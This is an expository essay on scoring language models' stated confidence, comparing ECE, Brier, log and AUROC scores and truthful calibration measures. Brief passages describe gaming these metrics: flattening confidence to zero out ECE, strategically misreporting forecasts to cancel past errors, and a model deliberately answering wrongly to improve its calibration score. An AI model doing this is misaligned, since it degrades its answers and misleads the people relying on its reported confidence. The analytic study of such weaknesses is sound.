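# Varied and constant confidence in language models scored on calibration

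## Stated confidence and the ways it is scored

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers questions users type in. Many of its answers are right, but the wrong ones read just as fluently. So researchers often also ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. If these probabilities were reliable, a hospital or a software firm could accept the confident answers and have a person review the doubtful ones. The study of whether they are reliable is called confidence calibration. Many of its tools come from weather forecasting, where people have graded statements like "70% chance of rain" for more than seventy years.

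Suppose two models each get seven questions right on the same ten-question test. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on six questions and gets five of them right, then states 40% on the other four and gets two right. Both models have 70% accuracy and 70% average confidence, so these two figures can't show which should get the better score.

Model B is more useful to a reader who has time to check only four of the ten answers. Checking the four answers it marked 40% catches two of the three mistakes. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so the reader can only choose four at random, which catches 1.2 mistakes on average. Model A's advantage is that its stated confidence exactly matches its accuracy. Which model ranks higher depends on which of the common scores is used.

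Model A follows a constant-confidence strategy (flat confidence, for short) and Model B a spread strategy. Spread is useful only if it is informative, meaning that the stated confidence rises and falls with the real chance of being right. A model could also produce spread by choosing numbers at random. The word "strategy" describes a pattern in the output and doesn't imply intent. Oliveira (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Metacognitive Probe*, a set of tests of model confidence that score "only behaviour the model emits", not any state inside it.

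### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 multiple-choice questions and, with each one, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. They asked for the answer and the number together in a format that a script can read. They scored refusals and replies that didn't fit the format as random answers at 25%, because leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse hard questions look better.

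This is stated confidence, called "verbalised" confidence in much of the literature. The model produces "85" as text, by the same process that produces "Paris", and nothing in that process ties the number to how often the model is right. The number also depends heavily on how the request is worded. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of asking and finds that the numbers from one format poorly predict those from another, with every correlation well below 0.60 and one slightly negative. It also matters when the model states the number, because many current models reason at length before they answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a number stated before the reasoning can only estimate how often the model solves that question, while a number stated afterwards can take the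 particular solution into account.

Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability and then choosing among them. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the answer position, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest as the model's confidence. For free-text answers, which usually have several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't score lower merely for being long. Companies often don't release these probabilities for their strongest models, which helps explain the interest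 in stated confidence.

A token probability measures how likely the wording is at a given point in a text, which isn't quite the chance that the answer is true. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them.

The remaining common signal is agreement among repeated samples. Researchers run the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the model gives the same answer. Terranova and colleagues ran each question ten times, so if seven runs gave the same letter, the confidence was 0.7. This requires ten times as many runs as asking once. The scale is also coarse, a limitation that *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes.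 Ten samples can only produce multiples of 0.1, and with four options, the most common answer always has a confidence of at least 0.3.

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement and then stated numbers. Three years earlier, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had found stated numbers better calibrated than the models' own probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often halving the calibration error. The models and question formats differed, so the two results needn't conflict. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the text in front of the answer reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. There is probably no general ranking of the signals, and a claim that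 one is better calibrated than another means little without a description of how they were measured.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, for every probability p it states, a fraction p of the answers given that probability are correct. Model A is calibrated on its ten questions because it states 70% for every answer and 70% of the answers are right. Discrimination is a separate property, which is whether right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones, regardless of the actual values.

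*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example of two calibrated forecasters who differ in how well they separate wet days from dry ones. It rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first is more useful. A third forecaster who gives 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day would be badly calibrated, off by 25 points each time, but would still separate the two perfectly. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct these forecasts by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. The constant 50% forecasts can't be corrected this way because they are the same on wet and dry days.

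### Scoring the two models by hand

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers there that were correct:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

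All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins. The upper bin contributes 0.6 × |0.833 − 0.9| = 0.04 and the lower bin contributes 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.04, for an ECE of 0.08. Lower is better, so Model A scores better. Some of Model B's 0.08 may be sampling noise, because the lower bin has only four answers and a true accuracy of 40% would produce about two correct. The result also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of Model B's answers were in a single bin, its ECE would also be 0, because its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7.

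The Brier score needs no bins. With p for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, it is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Each of Model A's seven right answers adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to its penalty, and each of its three wrong answers adds 0.49. The total is 2.10, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Model B's penalty is 0.01 for each of five right answers at 90%, 0.81 for the wrong one at 90%, 0.36 for each of two right answers at 40%, and 0.16 for each of two wrong ones at 40%. The total is 1.90, which gives a Brier score of 0.19. Lower is better here too, but Model B scores only slightly better because its one wrong answer at 90% accounts for more than two fifths of its penalty.

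The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and how predictable the outcomes are, and statisticians can split it into parts. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. This is lower, and therefore better, than the score of Model A, which gets 70% of its questions right. A low Brier score means the stated numbers came close to the outcomes, which can happen even when most of the answers are wrong.

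AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. Despite the name, there is no need to draw a curve. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the correct one has the higher confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, with C⁺ for the confidence of the correct answer and C⁻ for that of the wrong one:

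AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for no discrimination. For Model B, the right answer has the higher stated confidence in 10 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 9. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (10 + 4.5) / 21, or about 0.69. Halving all of Model B's stated confidences would not change its AUROC, which depends only on their order.

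A model with flat confidence gets its entire score from the half point for ties. The formula printed in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) counts only strict wins. Taken literally, it would give Model A a score of 0 and Model B 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 meant to represent chance. Ties are common in practice because models tend to state round numbers. Terranova and colleagues noticed a preference for multiples of 5.

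### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of a stated probability and an outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the lowest expected penalty by stating p. It is strictly proper if stating any other number gives a higher expected penalty (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*).

A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Say the true chance of being right is p and the model states x. Then the expected penalty is

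p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the model's number affects only (x − p)², which is smallest at x = p. If the true chance is 90%, the average penalty is 0.09 for stating 90%, 0.13 for stating 70%, and 0.10 for stating 100%. The plain distance |x − y| would reward different behavior. With a true chance of 70%, its average is 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to exaggerate.

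The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log(x) for a right answer and −log(1 − x) for a wrong one. It is far harsher at the extremes, where a single wrong answer at 100% makes the penalty infinite. In a set of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues examined, one of the four forecasters had an infinite average log score, although its Brier score ranked third. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that under such a rule, giving zero probability to something extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin".

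A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper, and its scores may then not reflect differences that matter. One such rule scores a model by how often its stated probability falls on the wrong side of 50%. It gives Model A and Model B the same score, 0.3.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, or strictly a scoring rule at all, because it can't grade a single answer. A model can also get the best ECE without stating its honest confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions in a very long test and a 50% chance on the other half. It gets an ECE of almost zero if it states 90% and 50% accordingly, but also if it states 70% throughout. The honest answers get the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21.

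*JUCAL* (2026) describes a way to exploit this well-known weakness of ECE. Replacing any classifier's top probability on every item with its overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes all information about individual items. On a test with a limited number of items, this constant confidence can even score better than the true probabilities, as Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. ECE is still good for detecting a model that states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Because it is not enough on its own, Finlay and colleagues report it alongside the Brier score and AUROC.

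### What "flat" can mean

Two models can both give one number all the time and have quite different things wrong with them, or nothing wrong at all.

Many models with flat confidence stay near 100%. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small open models 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of their answers, though most of them got between 59% and 76% of the questions right. Larger models can do this too. On one of Oliveira's tasks, which had twelve questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100 eleven times and 95 once. Such confidence is uninformative. It is also too high, which worsens both ECE and the Brier score. Cacioli attributes this pattern to the combination of model, prompt and task, so a different prompt might produce more variation.

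Constant confidence is harder to detect when it equals the model's overall accuracy. This is Model A's pattern, if its questions differed in difficulty. Its average confidence is right and its ECE is zero, but stating the same confidence for every answer doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Anyone with a graded test can also produce this pattern afterwards, using the *JUCAL* recipe.

Finally, the questions may be equally hard, so that nothing available to the model makes one answer more likely to be right than another. Stating the same confidence every time is then honest, and any variation would be noise that worsens the expected Brier score. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. Over a long run, no forecaster there can get a Brier score much below 0.25. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tried to write questions of this sort, such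 as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular date. Many models stated 25% confidence, but the stronger ones picked the right option far more often than one time in four, so 25% was too low for them.

Comparing the constant with the model's accuracy reveals the first of these patterns. The comparison can't distinguish an uninformative 70% from an honest one, because the stated numbers are the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence that the questions differed in difficulty for the model, such as token probabilities or agreement among samples that separate its right answers from its wrong ones on the same test.

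## What each score gives a model that always states the same number

If a model states the same confidence c on every question, its scores depend only on c and its accuracy a. In a 100-question version of the earlier test, the model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 easy questions right and a 50% chance on each of 50 hard ones. On average it gets 45 + 25 = 70 right, so a is 0.7. The figures below are long-run averages, and results from a single run would vary around them.

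### The payoff of a constant

All the answers fall in one bin, so the only gap that ECE can measure is the one between c and a:

ECE = |c − a|

A model that is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0 if it always states 0.7, and 0.30 if it always states 1.0. The formula doesn't refer to individual questions, so when the stated confidence is constant, ECE changes with the model's accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports nearly constant stated confidence in two small models that take images as well as text. The ECE of that confidence was roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most conditions because the models were usually right, but it rose to 0.65 with badly lit images. Even where ECE was low, the stated confidence was useless for finding errors. On clean images, its AUROC was 0.49 for one of the models, while a confidence signal taken from inside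 the same model scored 0.92. The calibration plots of the two looked alike.

For the Brier score, a share a of the answers is right and costs (1 − c)² each, and the rest cost c² each. This simplifies to

Brier = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

This formula comes from *External Correspondence* (1982), a study by the psychologist J. Frank Yates of how to grade human forecasters. The first part, a(1 − a), is the flat baseline, the lowest Brier score any constant can get. A model gets it by stating its accuracy. The second part is the penalty for stating any other number. In the example, stating 0.7 gives 0.21 and stating 1.0 gives 0.30. A small error raises the score only slightly, as stating 0.75 gives 0.2125.

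This penalty can also apply when a model's confidence varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that if a model's stated confidence always differs from its true chance of being correct by at least δ, its expected Brier score is at least δ² above the minimum. A model that varies between 90% and 100% on the hard questions is off by at least 0.4, so it scores at least 0.41 on them instead of 0.25.

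Under the logarithmic score, a model that always states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time has an average penalty of −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). This is also lowest at c = a. If a = 0.7, the penalty using natural logarithms is 0.61 for stating 0.7, 1.39 for 0.99 and infinite for 1.0.

AUROC is 0.5 for every constant, as it was for Model A.

A model whose constant confidence equals its accuracy gets a perfect ECE, a chance-level AUROC, and Brier and log scores in between. Choosing that constant takes some knowledge. Yates compares a layperson and a banker who each state one fixed probability that a personal loan will default, and the banker's number would probably be much closer to the real rate. Similarly, if a language model always states 70% and is right 70% of the time, the number reflects some information about its general ability on such questions, unless the match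 was luck.

### What honest variation is worth

Now suppose the model states 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones. Its ECE is still 0, but its Brier score is 0.17, the average of 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.25 on the hard ones. That is 0.04 better than the score of the best constant.

The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the true success rates, and this holds on any test. If question i has a chance pᵢ of success and the model states pᵢ, the expected penalty on that question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of pᵢ is a, and the average of pᵢ² is a² plus the variance, so

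average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = a − a² − Var(p) = a(1 − a) − Var(p)

In the example, each rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, and 0.2² is 0.04. If an honest model knows its chances, its advantage over the best constant is never negative, and it is zero only when all the questions are equally hard for the model.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the result to every strictly proper score. The honest model's gain over the constant model is always an average distance between the individual success rates and the overall rate, and the scoring rule determines how that distance is measured. The Brier score uses the squared difference. With the log score, the honest model's penalty is 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the constant model.

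AUROC rises to 0.74. Of the 70 right answers, 45 have a confidence of 0.9 and 25 have 0.5. Of the 30 wrong answers, 5 have 0.9 and 25 have 0.5. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of them and ties in 850. Ties count half, so AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. It can't get much closer to 1 here, even though the model's confidence matches each question's difficulty exactly, because the model gets half the hard questions wrong and can't predict which ones.

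Because the Brier gain is squared, small differences in difficulty improve the score very little. If the success rates were 75% and 65% instead, honest variation would improve the Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.2075. AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.56, which is easier to notice. A model's confidence could therefore go from uninformative to slightly informative without a visible change in its Brier score.

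### Murphy's decomposition

Real models don't know their chances exactly. To see what imperfect variation earns, it helps to split the Brier score into three terms, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the answers by stated confidence. Group k has nₖ of the N answers, all with confidence Pₖ, and a share oₖ of them is correct. Then

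Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(Pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

The reliability term measures calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution rewards a model for sorting its answers into groups with different success rates. Uncertainty is the baseline score that a model gets by always stating its overall success rate.

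In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert uses three Brier scores to show why the terms add up. The first is for the stated numbers, the second is for the same numbers after each is replaced with the actual success rate of its group, and the third is for the constant a. The reliability term is the first score minus the second, the resolution term is the third minus the second, and the uncertainty term is the third.

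A model that always states the same confidence puts every answer in one group, whose success rate is the model's overall accuracy, a, so its resolution is zero whatever number it states. A model that varies its confidence scores better than the best constant if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and worse if it is smaller.

Suppose a model flips a coin on each question to decide whether to state 0.9 or 0.5. It produces the same mix of numbers as the honest model, but 70% of its answers are right whichever number it states. Resolution is zero and the reliability term is 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.25 and ECE is 0.20. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) explains why random variation does worse than a constant. The Brier and log penalties are convex (they curve upwards), so the average penalty for two different numbers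 is higher than the penalty for their average. A forecaster with no information about individual cases therefore does best by repeating one number.

Another model is less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, but too confident on both. It states 0.99 on the easy questions and 0.80 on the hard ones. This ranks the easy questions above the hard ones, so its AUROC is 0.74 and its resolution is 0.04, both the same as the honest model's. Its reliability term is 0.049, nearly all of it from stating 0.80 on questions it gets right half the time. Its Brier score is 0.219, slightly worse than the constant's 0.21, and any constant from 0.61 to 0.79 would score better than this model.

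| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | Log | AUROC | Reliability term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.5 on hard | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 or 0.5 at random | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.99 on easy, 0.80 on hard | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.049 | 0.04 |

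Under the Brier score, varying confidence beats the best constant only if the variation is informative and the numbers are roughly calibrated. The more the questions differ in success rate, the more calibration error is tolerable. If a model adds the same error d to every true chance, the reliability term is d², and the model still beats the best constant as long as d is smaller than the standard deviation of the success rates. With rates of 90% and 50%, that allows up to 20 points of error, though confidence can't go above 100%. With rates of 75% and 65%, five points of overconfidence cancel the gain over the best constant.

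The result also depends on the scoring rule. Bröcker notes that a proper score can rank a better-informed but miscalibrated forecaster either above or below a worse-informed one. A model that states 99.9% on the easy questions and 70% on the hard ones gets a Brier score of 0.195, which is better than the constant model's. Its log score of 0.74 is clearly worse than the constant model's, because it gets one easy question in ten wrong and the log penalty for a wrong answer at 99.9% is very large.

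The overconfident spread has a worse Brier score than the constant, but one reason to prefer it is that its overconfidence can be corrected. Zhu and Ebert, in training material on weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't add resolution. Replacing the spread's 0.99 with 0.9 and its 0.80 with 0.5 would lower its Brier score to 0.17.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares confidence stated in words such as "fairly confident", converted into probabilities, with agreement among ten samples. The test used 842 questions, of which small Qwen models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, largely because it stayed close to the 28% average. Agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, which outweighed its worse calibration and gave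 it the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Selecting a signal by ECE alone would therefore favor the one that is less useful for finding mistakes.

Murphy's terms add up exactly only if every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. Most studies sort answers into ten confidence bins instead, which leaves a small remainder. For stated confidence, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds remainders of 0.003 to 0.006. These remainders are larger than the gain in the 75% and 65% example, so small differences in published resolution figures deserve some caution.

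### Setting the constant forecaster to zero

The flat baseline changes with accuracy, from 0.25 for a model that is right half the time to 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. The random guesser's 0.1875 in *ConfidenceBench* comes from the same formula at 25% accuracy. Raw Brier scores therefore depend on both how well a model judges its answers and how predictable those answers were. In an example from Yates, two doctors estimate the probability that patients have a disease. Doctor A has a Brier score of 0.13 and Doctor B has 0.23, so A looks better. But only 10% of A's patients had the disease, and A did worse than a constant estimate of 10%, which would have scored 0.09. Doctor B did better than the baseline of 0.2475 for B's patients, 45% of whom had the disease.

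Weather forecasters deal with this by reporting a skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier / a(1 − a)

The skill score is 0 for a model that always states the best constant and 1 for a model with perfect foresight. In the running example, the honest model scores 0.19, the overconfident one −0.04, the random one −0.19, and the one that always states 100% scores −0.43. The honest model's reports use all the available information about its chances of being right, so no honest report could score above 0.19 there. A low skill score can therefore mean that the questions didn't allow a much higher one.

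Only the best constant scores zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that if a strictly proper score averages a separate penalty for each forecast, it can't have the same expected value for every constant. Its expected value must be best at c = a and worse everywhere else. AUROC does give every constant 0.5, but it is calculated by comparing pairs of answers instead of averaging penalties, and it doesn't measure whether the numbers are accurate.

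Beating the constant can be hard. Yates asked 38 students and staff at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them, so always stating 65% for the home team would have scored 0.2275. Only nine people did better, and fifteen did worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50%. Their forecasts contained some information, since they gave the home team an average of 7.4 percentage points more in games that it won, but the forecasters varied their numbers far more than that information justified. Twenty games is a small test, and the comparison with 65% is slightly unfair because nobody could have known that figure in advance.

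The same comparison works for language models that forecast events, except that the constant is the share of questions that resolve "yes" instead of the model's accuracy. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, without search tools. On about 1,500 recent questions, the constant scored 0.216. Four Claude models, none among the newest, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which gives skill scores of about 0.11 to 0.15. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored roughly the same as the constant, and one with 7 billion scored worse.

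*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse results on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting site. Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of 0.057, and the other four models scored between −0.41 and −0.80. At least one of the negative scores, GPT-5.2's, is doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 on just one question. Yet it answered 65% of the questions correctly when only 40% resolved "yes", so it must have answered "no" at least 76 times, almost always with a number above 50. It was probably stating confidence in its own answer. If so, the scoring treated its confident, correct "no" answers as serious errors.

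The choice of constant also affects the result. Siegert argues that the overall average is often too weak a baseline, because simple patterns in the data can improve on it. In Nel's test, 60% of the questions about companies resolved "yes" but only 21% of those about elections did. Stating each category's rate would have scored about 0.225, about the same as Claude's 0.227. Part of the improvement over the overall average is luck, because the rates were calculated from the same 300 questions they were scored on. Still, a model can get a positive skill score just by recognising the subject of a question.

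Jolliffe and Stephenson also describe another drawback of taking the baseline from the test itself, which is that the skill score is, strictly speaking, no longer proper except in the limit of a very large test. When the outcome is whether the model's own answer is right, the model influences the baseline as well as the forecast. It could answer wrongly on purpose to make its confidence more accurate, which is a concern when developers train models on these scores.

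### When a constant is the honest answer

So far the model has either known which questions were hard or had a way of finding out. Now suppose it can't tell. Half the questions still have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, but nothing it can detect separates them. For each question, the model's best estimate is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

and it should state 0.7 every time. The numbers 0.9 and 0.5 are correct for somebody who can see the difference, but the model would have to guess which to use, and the coin-flip example showed that guessing raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25.

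As Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, the best report under any strictly proper score is the probability of being correct given the information available. If that information implies the same chance of success on every question, the best report is the same number each time, even if some questions are harder than others.

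Srey and colleagues also show how far poor information limits discrimination. Write I for the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For scores without ties,

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / 2a(1 − a) )

At an accuracy of 0.7, mutual information of 0.001 (in natural-log units) keeps AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55, and rewording the confidence scale cannot move it outside that range. The bound is loose when mutual information is higher. In the honest 0.9 and 0.5 example, mutual information is about 0.10 and the bound allows an AUROC of 0.99, but the actual value is 0.74.

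The information available to a model can also change while it works on a question, which is why Finlay and colleagues treat confidence stated before and after reasoning separately. If a model succeeds on 70% of a set of questions and its failures can't be predicted, stating 70% at the start is honest. But if a failed attempt leaves evidence, such as a calculation that doesn't check out, repeating 70% at the end would ignore that evidence.

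This defence of the constant only supports stating 70%, the model's real success rate. It doesn't justify always stating 95%, or retreating to 50%. Yates found that people moved their forecasts towards 50% when they felt they knew little about the teams. But home teams won 65% of the games, so always stating 50% scored 0.0225 worse than always stating 65%. People's ratings of their own knowledge also had almost no relation to how well they forecast, so feeling ignorant was a poor guide to when a cautious number was appropriate.

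A model may be unable to use a signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, such as agreement among samples, when it states a number. If it can't distinguish the questions it is more likely to answer correctly, a benchmark that deducts points for low spread penalises it for an honest report. Varying its numbers at random to avoid the deduction would make its Brier score worse.

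## Why calibration error on a finite test can punish honest variation

Over a long enough run, the honest model and the constant model from the 100-question example both have an ECE of 0, but neither is likely to score 0 on a single test of 100 questions. The honest model states 0.5 on the 50 hard questions, but it will rarely get exactly 25 of them right. If it gets 28 right, ECE counts the gap of 0.06 as calibration error, even though 0.5 was the correct confidence. Because ECE uses absolute values, a bin where the model got more answers right than its confidence implied can't offset a bin where it got fewer.

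### Chance error in the 100-question example

If a bin has n answers, each with a chance p of being right, the share that turns out right will differ from p by an average of roughly

0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The exact averages are 0.033 for the 50 easy questions and 0.056 for the 50 hard ones. Each bin has half the answers, so the honest model's expected ECE is about 0.045. The constant model has all 100 answers in one bin. Its number of right answers has a variance of 50 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.25 = 17, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 answers and an expected ECE of about 0.033. The constant model gets the better score, although both models are perfectly calibrated and the honest one is more informative.

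The constant model has this advantage because chance errors can cancel within a bin but not between bins. Suppose the models get 47 easy questions right, two more than expected, and 22 hard ones, three fewer than expected. The honest model's ECE is (2 + 3)/100 = 0.05. The constant model expected 70 right answers and got 69, so its ECE is 0.01. The two ECEs would have been equal if both groups had come out above expectation or both below, and no result could have given the constant model the higher ECE.

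Hartline and colleagues prove in general that replacing each stated probability in a set with the set's average never increases the error under ECE or the other calibration measures known at the time, whatever the outcomes were. Even a constant that isn't right can score better than honest variation. In the example, always stating 0.73 gives an expected ECE of about 0.041, compared with 0.045 for the honest model.

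Using more bins makes this worse. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with n answers spread over m bins, an honest forecaster's chance error grows in proportion to √(m/n), while a constant forecaster's stays in proportion to 1/√n. Ten equally full bins thus produce roughly three times the chance error of one. In the extreme case, the honest model states a slightly different number each time, such as 0.901 and then 0.902, and the scorer groups only identical numbers. Every answer is then its own group, with a success rate of 0 or 1. The average gap is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 on easy questions and 0.50 on hard ones, so the model's ECE is about 0.34. A longer test wouldn't reduce this error if the numbers never repeat, but it would with two fixed bins. On 10,000 questions, the expected ECE with two bins is 0.0045 for the honest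 model and 0.0033 for the constant one.

The number of bins can also change which models look well calibrated. Lu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and saved many versions of each during training. They used separate images to adjust each version's confidence, then scored it on 5,000 test images. For one classifier, trained 40 times on different amounts of data, the rank correlation between ECE and the error rate was 0.97 with 2,000 bins, about zero with 20 and −0.28 with 5. So the more accurate versions looked better calibrated with 2,000 bins but tended to look worse calibrated with 5. With 2,000 bins, each bin held 2.5 images on average, so the score probably reflected mostly how predictable the outcomes were.

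### Measures that don't reward a false report

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances minimizes their expected error by stating them, whatever those chances are. Truthfulness extends the idea of a proper scoring rule from single answers to a set of answers scored together. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term.

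A measure that gives every forecaster a score of zero is truthful, since nobody can gain by lying, but it is useless. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore add two requirements. A measure is complete if a calibrated forecaster's average error shrinks to zero as the test gets longer, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's doesn't. The exact definitions vary between papers. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because the honest model's score stays near 0.17 however many questions it answers. ECE with suitable bins meets both requirements but isn't truthful.

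So far the forecaster has stated all its numbers before learning any outcomes. If it learns each outcome before making the next forecast, it has another way to lower its ECE. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in three equal blocks, say of 100 days each. Rain is a fair coin flip on each of the first 100 days. The next 100 days are certain to be dry and the last 100 wet, and the forecaster knows all this.

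The honest forecaster states 50%, then 0%, then 100%. Suppose it rains on 56 of the first 100 days. The 50% forecasts are off by 0.06 and make up a third of the total, so the ECE is 0.02. A strategic forecaster also states 50% for the first 100 days, sees six more rainy days than expected, and then states 50% on 12 days it knows will be dry. It has now stated 50% on 112 days, exactly 56 of them rainy, so its ECE is 0. If it had rained on only 44 of the first 100 days, the forecaster would have misreported 12 wet days instead. The 12 false forecasts worsen its Brier score from 0.083 to 0.093.

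The trick also works when outcomes are uncertain. Haghtalab and colleagues studied smooth calibration error, a variant of ECE that changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. They show that for any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total error is at least on the order of √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep its total error to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

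One remedy is to flip a coin for each event to decide whether it counts, then average the smooth calibration error over all possible selections. A forecaster can no longer cancel its past errors precisely, because it doesn't know which of them will count. Honesty is approximately optimal under this measure, meaning that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable, however long the sequence.

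Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, add the practical requirement that a low error should guarantee that people lose little by acting on the forecasts. They prove that a complete measure with this guarantee can't be truthful in general, even approximately. The conflict depends on finely tuned probabilities and largely disappears if a little random noise shifts each event's chance.

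### A truthful measure for a fixed set of questions

Most tests of language models are not sequential in this sense. The model answers each question separately and doesn't learn its results along the way. For this setting Hartline and colleagues found a complete and sound measure that is exactly truthful, the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It works as follows:

1. Draw a cutoff at random between 0 and 1, and divide the answers into those with stated confidence below the cutoff and the rest.
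2. In each of the two bins, add up stated confidence minus outcome over all the answers, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of questions.
4. Average the result over all possible cutoffs.

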